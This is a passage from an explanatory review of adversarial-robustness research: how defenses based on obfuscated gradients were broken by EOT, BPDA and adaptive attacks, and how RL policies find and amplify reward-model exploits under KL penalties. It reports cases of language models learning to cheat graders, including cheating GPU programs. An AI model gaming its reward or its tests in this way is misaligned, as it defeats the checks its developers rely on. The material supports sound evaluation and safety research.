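Some defenses make random choices each time they classify an image. One, which Uesato and colleagues also attacked, randomly resizes and pads the image. Another, stochastic activation pruning, switches off randomly chosen neurons. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw learns how to fool the classifier under that draw, but the defense draws again when it classifies the altered image.

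The answer is to attack the average over the draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))$$

where $t$ is a random transformation from the defense's own distribution $T$. At each step the attacker samples several transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves along the mean. The parts of the gradient that vary from draw to draw tend to cancel, and the direction that hurts the classifier under most draws remains.

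Stochastic activation pruning had been tested only with a single gradient step, and its accuracy fell to 0% against an attack that used ten random draws per step. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing and padding, reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns. It dismissed an attack on the full distribution as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its few patterns. When they drew new ones throughout the search, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

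A defense can combine randomness with operations that have no derivative. One set of input transformations included a method that rebuilds a picture from small patches of other pictures, partly at random. The strongest versions had a reported accuracy of over 60%. An attack combining EOT and BPDA reduced the strongest version's accuracy to 0% and made the network give whichever wrong label the attacker had picked.

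### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defenses run a long loop before they classify. Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a picture resembling the training data. Given an input, the defense searches by gradient descent for the $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ is closest to the input, then classifies that picture instead. This was meant to replace a manipulated digit with an ordinary one.

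To get the gradient through such a loop, an attacker has to multiply the derivatives of all its steps. The product can become too small or too large to give a search much guidance. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about $10^{-15}$, and fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million.

Reparameterization, a change of variables, removes the loop from the calculation. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing an $h$ whose outputs the defense $g$ leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The gradient then only has to pass through $h$ and the classifier. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself, and the attack solves

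$$\min_z\; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original image $x$. The second is small when the classifier misclassifies the generated image, and $c$ sets the balance between them. Athalye and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image this way, in under a minute each. The changes were 1.46 times as large as those that fooled the undefended classifier.

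These examples would defeat a version of Defense-GAN that always found the nearest generated picture. The actual program finds it only approximately, so it shifts even pictures that came from the generator, which makes the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the program with BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images, leaving it with 55% accuracy. At least part of that accuracy came from the imprecise search, since the defense's underlying principle gave no protection.

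BPDA also worked against PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defense whose accuracy SPSA had reduced to below 10%. The PixelDefend paper had claimed 46% accuracy and set aside attacks on the complete system as too hard to compute. Athalye and colleagues treated the cleaning step as the identity on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%. Since two such different attacks gave similar results, neither result is likely to be a quirk of the attack used.

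### Nine defenses from one conference

All of these newer defenses came from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Athalye and colleagues took every accepted paper that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, except two with mathematical proofs, which left nine. They kept to each paper's own threat model.

| Defense | Images | Limit | Accuracy under attack | Technique |
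|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% | BPDA |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% | High-confidence examples |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (root mean square) | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% | EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% | BPDA |
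| Defense-GAN | Digits | 0.005 (root mean square) | 55% | BPDA |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% | Gradient attack |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% | Gradient attack |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy under attack on digits, a much easier task than the CIFAR-10 photographs on which adversarial training kept 47%, so the higher figure does not make it more robust.

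Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, not as a defense. It measures how an image's internal representation is spaced relative to its nearest neighbors. In the original paper, a gradient attack on the detector never succeeded. The gradient is computed relative to the image's current neighbors, but those neighbors change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

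Athalye and colleagues could not lower the claimed accuracy under attack of the two defenses based on adversarial training, and they believe that one of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, does not obfuscate gradients. That method is hard to apply at the scale of ImageNet, however, and training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. The claimed accuracy of the other defense, cascade adversarial training, was just 16%, the lowest in the group, because its developers had already tested it against a strong attack. Ranking the defenses by their published numbers would therefore have put one of the few sound results near the bottom.

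This sample is better evidence of how common the problem was than the five defenses of Uesato and colleagues, who had picked four because they looked suspicious, but it comes from one conference in one year. The researchers were not obviously careless, since each team argued that its defense could resist an attacker who knew about it. But several teams mistook the obstacle that stopped their attack for a strength of the defense, as Papernot and colleagues had done with the tiny gradients. One team attributed its defense's robustness to the attacker not knowing the random draws, another to the computation needed to cover them all, and a third to the difficulty of differentiating through a loop.

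Athalye and colleagues object in particular to calling a defense more robust because attacks on it take longer. If two defenses have the same errors, one that takes ten seconds per image to attack is, in their view, no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Five warning signs

A tester can often notice masked gradients without knowing their cause. Athalye and colleagues list five signs, and in each an attack does worse than it would if its search were working.

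1. Single-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack with full access to the network is strictly stronger, so a worse result suggests that it has become stuck at a local optimum.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network and could run any black-box attack as well. If the attacker with less information does better, the extra information, mainly the gradient, must be misleading.
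3. Attacks without a limit on the change fall short of 100%. An attacker who may alter an image completely can replace it with a picture of something else, so any classifier should fail.
4. Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss. Even 100,000 random points in the permitted region should not beat a search with a useful gradient.
5. A larger limit does not help the attack. The larger region contains the smaller one and many more images besides, so success should rise markedly.

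The rounding filter shows three of these signs. About 46% of the points between 0.44 and 0.68 lie below 0.55, so random sampling finds an error almost at once. The gradient attack finds none because it never moves, and raising or removing the limit doesn't help.

Some of the broken defenses showed signs of obfuscated gradients in their own published tests. Thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network. An attack that could change the input without limit succeeded less than 5% of the time against the strongest version of Defense-GAN.

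The signs can also reveal gradient masking that nobody designed. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that networks trained on fast-gradient examples resisted white-box attacks better than they resisted black-box attacks. Training against a single-step attack had made the networks' gradients misleading to that attack. An attack that moved the image at random before following the gradient worked better.

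### Passing all five is not proof

Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case of masking, but later papers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns during adversarial training how much to add. It showed none of the five signs in its inventors' own tests.

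Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise and attacked them with ten steps of projected gradient descent. They then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with gradients averaged over many draws of the noise, as in EOT. These are the accuracies for the version that learns one noise level per layer:

| Network and limit | No noise | Noise, ordinary attack | Noise, averaged gradients |
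|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

DeiT-S is an image classifier built on the transformer architecture. Under the ordinary attack, the noise appears to help every network, by almost ten percentage points in one case. When the attack averages gradients, each noisy network does worse than the same network without noise. The other versions of the defense that Popovic and colleagues tested followed the same pattern under the ten-step attack. Under the single-step attack, some of them kept a small advantage even after averaging, so the ten-step attack was needed to show that the benefit was not real.

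The checklist probably missed this case because the masking was only partial. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, so an iterative attack can beat a single step and random sampling, and it can do better when the limit grows. All five comparisons come out in the expected order even though the attack misses many errors. The signs compare one search with another, so they cannot reveal errors that all the searches miss. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but caution that some masking may escape that test too.

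## Attacks fitted to the defense

Researchers kept overestimating their defenses even after they knew about masked gradients, because masking is only one reason an attack can fail. An attack can also stop too early or optimize for something other than the error that would break the defense. Researchers therefore came to call an attack strong when it suited the defense under test. Carlini and colleagues point out that no attack is strongest in every case, because each one makes assumptions about the model.

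An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs with knowledge of the particular defense. Running a standard attack for longer helps only if the search is already heading toward errors. Against the rounding filter in the earlier example, a gradient attack could take a million steps and never leave 0.56, but one step was enough once the attacker accounted for the rounding. Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary projected gradient descent levels off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

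### Rules for a careful test

The guide by Carlini and colleagues begins with the threat model, because without one no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. A developer may still keep a small secret, such as the random numbers a defense draws for each image. The secret must be easy to replace, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

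The tester should attack the whole defense, from the input to the final answer, including any filter or detector. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defense. They also warn against using standard attacks with default settings, because researchers tuned those settings on earlier defenses.

To check that an attack has converged, the tester doubles the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had stopped too early. On CIFAR-10, attacks with full access to the network usually converge within 1,000 steps, though researchers have occasionally needed a million. Passing this check shows only that more steps of the same search won't help.

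A tester should also vary the permitted size of the change and plot accuracy against it. If every pixel may move by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Higher measured accuracy at that size means that the attack is failing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense whose developers cited this curve as evidence that they were not masking gradients, even though accuracy was still nearly 40% at a change of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials. They removed it, changed the loss and restarted the attack from several points. Accuracy at a change of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

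A tester who runs several attacks has to combine the results image by image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on the first 50 of 100 images and another fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone leaves the classifier with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both leaves it with 0%. Nearly identical attacks add little, because they tend to fail on the same images.

Carlini and colleagues also advise trying any new attack on a model that is known to be broken, or that the tester has broken on purpose. If the attack misses the known flaws, its failure against a new defense is little evidence that the defense works. They do not treat their checklist as sufficient, because a worthless defense could pass every item. Some of the strongest defenses, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not meet all the items.

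### Thirteen defenses and their original tests

By 2020 most developers had accepted that they should test adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They then picked thirteen defenses from recent leading conferences, chosen for variety. Three of the papers contained no explicit adaptive test, but most of the others did. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defenses using only existing techniques.

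One defense mostly needed a longer attack. It combines several networks and trains them to spread their probabilities over the wrong classes in different ways, so that a single change to the image is less likely to fool them all. Its developers had used many attacks, but three of these were almost the same and took only ten steps each. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues improved the search in stages:

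| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second, different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with the second attack | 0% |

Using more than 250 steps made no difference. The second attack starts from a misclassified picture far from the original and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers until it is close to the original.

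Running gradient attacks for more steps did not overcome k-winners-take-all, a defense that deliberately makes gradients useless. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept and makes the network's scores jump. The developers ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and also tried adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. They reported 50.0% accuracy when they added adversarial training to the defense.

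Tramèr and colleagues first attacked k-winners-take-all with 400 steps of projected gradient descent. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. When they plotted the loss around an image, it was nearly flat until a very small change to the image made it jump. The gradient on one flat patch gave no information about the next, so they estimated the average slope over a wider neighborhood, using 20,000 random changes to the image at each step. After 100 steps, this attack had reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy above 40% on the same kind of network, so adding k-winners-take-all had made the network less robust, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

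In a third case the gradients were fine, but the attack had the wrong objective. The defense uses an ordinary classifier and one detector for each class, and rejects an image unless the detector for the predicted class accepts it. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a dog as a cat, but the truck detector has the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. The attack then keeps raising the truck score, however many steps it runs, and the cat detector still rejects the picture.

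Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and altered the image to push both the classifier and that class's detector toward that class. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images. The team had expected this defense to withstand their attacks, because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defenses. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had tested adaptive attacks on twelve recent language-model defenses, and that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations had reported near-zero attack success for most of the twelve.

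### A fixed set of attacks

Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that did not depend on the tester's skill. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds.

- **Auto-PGD with the usual loss.** This version of projected gradient descent chooses its own step size. It begins with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.
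- **Auto-PGD with a new loss.** It runs separately against up to nine wrong classes.
- **FAB.** This attack uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error.
- **Square Attack.** It searches at random and uses only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio, deals with the fault that defensive distillation exploited by accident. In its basic form it is

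$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{m_1 - m_3}$$

where $c$ is the correct class's logit, $w$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $m_1$ and $m_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives $-200/400$, which is the same number, so large logits no longer flatten the loss. The loss becomes positive only when the network gets the image wrong.

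The choice of loss greatly changed some results. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 0% with the new loss. The network's developers had reported 31.4%.

AutoAttack lowered the published figures for 48 of the 49 networks mentioned earlier, eight of them by more than 30 percentage points. It also lowered all nine results for defenses that make random choices, seven of them by more than ten points. For the one network among the 49 whose figure it did not lower, it came within 0.03 points of the published result. That network's developers had used an attack with 200 steps and 180 restarts, far more computation than AutoAttack uses.

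A fixed test can still miss errors, as k-winners-take-all again shows. On one such network with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack measured 18.50%. FAB found no errors, and the random search did better than every gradient attack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) gave the random search 30 attempts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever the random search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, which is one sign of masked gradients.

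RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. To keep the standard test reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that make random choices, or that run an optimization loop before answering. These are roughly the designs that had produced obfuscated gradients. Excluding them makes the leaderboard's numbers more trustworthy, but the numbers do not show how well AutoAttack would do on the excluded defenses.

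In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 66.56% for changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on a testing tool, gives 70.69% as the state of the art. Croce and colleagues noted that the leading entries were still versions of adversarial training with projected gradient descent, improved by extra data and other refinements. The method still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) found robust CIFAR-10 networks 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on these images than ordinary networks of the same architecture. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, though it has remained robust in tests while many other defenses have not.

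### Large drops and small ones

Better attacks did not reduce all reported figures equally. Defenses that had mainly hidden their errors lost nearly everything, as k-winners-take-all did. Adversarially trained networks often lost only a few points. The best-studied example is the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which researchers have attacked for years with methods of many kinds:

| Attack | Accuracy |
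|---|---|
| Attacks in the 2017 paper, from weakest to strongest | 60.3% to 45.8% |
| Published figure that Croce and Hein used for comparison | 47.04% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% |
| FAB | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, usual loss | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 44.28% |
| All four AutoAttack methods together | 44.04% |

The network in the 2017 paper may differ slightly from the one that Croce and Hein tested, since their accuracies on unaltered images were 87.3% and 87.14%. Even so, the strongest attack in the original paper came within two points of the AutoAttack result. The SPSA attack of 2018, which needs no gradients, also did not improve on gradient attacks on this network. By 2021 the best and second-best known attacks on it differed by 0.03 points. When attacks this different reach almost the same figure, they are unlikely to all be missing many adversarial examples, although they could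 be. The weakest attack of 2017 still overstated accuracy by about 16 points.

Some defenses are robust on some inputs and only appear robust on others. Tramèr and colleagues examined one that mixes each input with random other images and averages the network's answers. Its developers applied it to an adversarially trained network with 42.5% robust accuracy and reported about 57% under their own adaptive attack. That attack ran several separate, ineffective searches and averaged the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients within a single search, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, which left the robustness from adversarial training but almost none of the claimed improvement.

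Croce and Hein's results include a similar middle group. Five CIFAR-10 networks had reported accuracies between 57% and 69%, and AutoAttack lowered these by 23 to 40 points, leaving 27% to 37%. One of the five had the highest published accuracy of any CIFAR-10 network tested at that limit, 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.45%, below the accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues, whose reported accuracy was only 47.04%.

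A weak test's result may be nearly right or badly wrong, and the number alone does not show which. Croce and Hein tested two networks with almost the same published accuracy, 57.4% and 57.23%. Under AutoAttack, the first network's accuracy fell to 54.92% and the second's to 34.22%. Two reward models with equally low hacking rates could differ just as much in how exploitable they are.

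## What reinforcement learning against a reward model searches

Premise 3 treats mild reinforcement learning as a limited search for a reward model's errors. Such training computes gradients through the policy's own probabilities and uses the reward model only to score the responses the policy samples.

### Learning from sampled responses

Leaving out the KL penalty for now, the goal is a high expected reward $J$, whose gradient is

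$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. Nobody can average over every possible response, so the algorithm samples some and averages over those. Each sampled response moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more likely, by an amount that depends on its score. A response outside the sample adds nothing to the update, however high its score would have been.

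GRPO weights each response by comparing it with the others for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average score and $s$ its standard deviation. If every response to a hard problem scores zero, all the weights are zero. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) points out that the policy then learns nothing from that problem, apart from any effect of the KL term. A single success among failures, on the other hand, gets a large weight. If one response in 16 scores 1 and the rest score 0, its weight is about 3.9, compared with 1 when half of them succeed. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write programs for graphics processors, describes the result. When a model could not write a working program, its cheating responses were probably the only ones to earn any reward, and the normalization reinforced them disproportionately. Training can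 therefore ignore an exploit for a long time and then amplify it quickly once it turns up in a few samples.

An unsampled exploit resembles an error behind a masked gradient, since both exist without giving the search any signal. A smooth substitute for the rounding filter exposed the errors behind it, but smoothing a reward model would not reveal an unsampled exploit, because policy-gradient training never uses the reward's slope. Training misses the exploit because the policy rarely produces it, so the remedy is to take more samples or to start from a policy that produces such responses more often.

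Studies of mathematical and programming tasks suggest that this limit matters in practice. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that trained policies mostly produce responses that the starting model could already produce. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that policies increasingly produced responses that were already likely under the starting model. Both papers study correct reasoning, but exploits are sampled in the same way.

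The limit is not absolute, because all responses share the same parameters. An update that makes moderately long answers more likely can also make very long ones more likely before the policy has written any. After many updates, the policy may therefore find exploits that it was very unlikely to sample at the start of training.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty adds a second limit, which would apply even if the policy could sample every response. For a single prompt, training with the penalty tries to maximize

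$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities $\pi(y)$ adding up to 1. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ leaves $\log\pi_0(y) + R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. The optimal policy is therefore

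$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that no other policy does as well: the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

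At the optimum, the reward multiplies each response's starting probability, and every extra $\beta$ of reward contributes another factor of $e$, about 2.7. Suppose the starting model writes an exploit once in a hundred million responses. (This is the combined probability of every response that uses the trick, since any particular long text is far rarer.) The exploit scores 2 units above ordinary responses, which all score alike. Its share at the optimum is

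$$\frac{10^{-8}e^{2/\beta}}{1-10^{-8}+10^{-8}e^{2/\beta}}$$

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Exploit's share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02% |
| 0.15 | 0.6% |
| 0.12 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 83% |

Halving the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 turns the exploit from a rare behavior into the policy's main one. But a million samples from the starting model have only a 1% chance of containing it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected about 19.3 million responses across 325 training runs, or about 59,000 per run. If all of these responses had come from the starting model, the chance of at least one containing this exploit would be about 18%. For a single run of average size, it would be 0.06%.

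### Two reasons why an exploit may be missing

In this example, a developer could observe a hacking rate of practically zero for two different reasons. At $\beta=0.2$, the penalty suppresses the exploit. Even if the policy found it, the exploit's share would settle at 0.02%, so training for longer at the same setting is safe. At $\beta=0.1$, a policy that never uses the exploit has not reached its optimum, and more samples, a lucky draw or a different starting model could make its use of the exploit rise rapidly.

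*Countdown-Code* reports a real case of the second kind, in which one model learned to cheat only after fine-tuning had made it more likely to try. Deliberately planting a known exploit in the policy can help distinguish the two cases.

The example also favors the exploit by giving all ordinary responses the same score. Suppose instead that 1% of them are excellent and score 1 unit above the rest. Under a moderate penalty ($\beta=0.1$), the excellent responses take most of the probability and the exploit's share drops from 83% to about 2%, even though the reward model still scores the exploit higher. Under a weaker penalty ($\beta=0.05$), the exploit's share is back above 99%.

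Real training may not reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when $\beta$ is small, a language model that cannot represent the optimal distribution may instead collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs. The formula is therefore a more reliable guide to what the penalty allows than to how a particular run will end.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the example, the exploit gained a fixed 2 units. A KL penalty offers much less protection if rare responses can receive extreme scores, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the reward model's error. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential:

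$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } t>0$$

If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Such a policy almost always behaves like the starting policy, but very occasionally writes a response with an enormous reward.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so the starting model exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that does so once in a thousand responses gains at least 1 unit of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. A policy that exceeds a million once in a million responses gains a similar amount, with a divergence below 0.00003. If the chance of a reward above $t$ is instead $e^{-t}$, a light tail, gaining 1 unit this way requires a divergence of about 1 at either level.

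Meanwhile, the policy's true utility can stay where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also proved that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then true utility at the optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens, but they doubt that the independence holds in practice.

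To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens followed a roughly normal distribution, which has light tails. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

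Because random samples rarely reach extreme scores, Kwa and colleagues also used a gradient-guided search for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, or one chance in $10^{582}$. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

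These results make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for the two reward models, though Kwa and colleagues caution that a stronger search might find more extreme scores. They also show how much a language model's tendency to write natural language restricts its search. No realistic number of samples would produce that string, whatever the value of $\beta$. Similarly, the theorem about heavy tails proves that a harmful policy exists under a small KL budget, but not that training would find it. In the example, the policy would have to sample a one-in-a-billion response before training could reach that harmful policy.

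*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) restates the result and proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme rewards. It proves that the new penalty keeps reward inflation bounded for a broad class of tails at any fixed budget.

### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quality changes as optimization continues. Their gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

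They compared two ways of optimizing. Reinforcement learning used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

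$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. (Gao and colleagues call them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight.) For both methods, the gold score rises and then declines, while the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

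For reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for proxy reward models of every size. Larger ones mainly had a smaller $b$, which delays the decline. A short run is therefore a poor way to tell a fragile reward model from a sturdier one. Suppose two reward models both have $a=1$, but $b$ is 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second (the numbers are invented). At $d=1$ both have raised the gold score by exactly 1. At $d=12.2$ the gain has fallen to zero for the first and is about 6 for the second.

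In their experiments, the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same amount of optimization, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the strength of searches that use different methods.

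Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* offers an explanation for the early rise. It treats optimization as picking the best of many responses with normally distributed quality, using only noisy comparisons, and finds that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

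$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The paper tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gold scores closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. Under the formula, that 500-fold increase in data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. All these tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they confirm the pattern for an idealized optimizer but don't test actual policy training.

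### Steps, prompts and chance

The number of training steps limits the search, and no fixed number is enough for every run. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming exercises with exploitable grading. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. Models that hacked more often at the start of training did not always reach onset sooner.

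The onset of hacking also depended on the learning rate, the number of responses sampled per prompt and the order of the exercises. Hacking began earlier with more responses per prompt, as one would expect if sampling limits the search. Ordering the exercises from easy to hard made hacking worse. Deng and colleagues found a better order for the same exercises, which let them train for 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

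Chance also had a large effect on onset. Estimates from five runs of the typical onset in five other runs with identical settings were off by 23.5% on average. A developer who sees no onset in a single run may have stopped shortly before it, or may have happened to get a slow run.

The training prompts also limit what the search covers. A reward model might overrate invented citations in legal answers, but if the training set has no legal questions, the policy may never write such a citation, and then the fault won't affect any score. Training on more prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal the fault.

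### More capable policies

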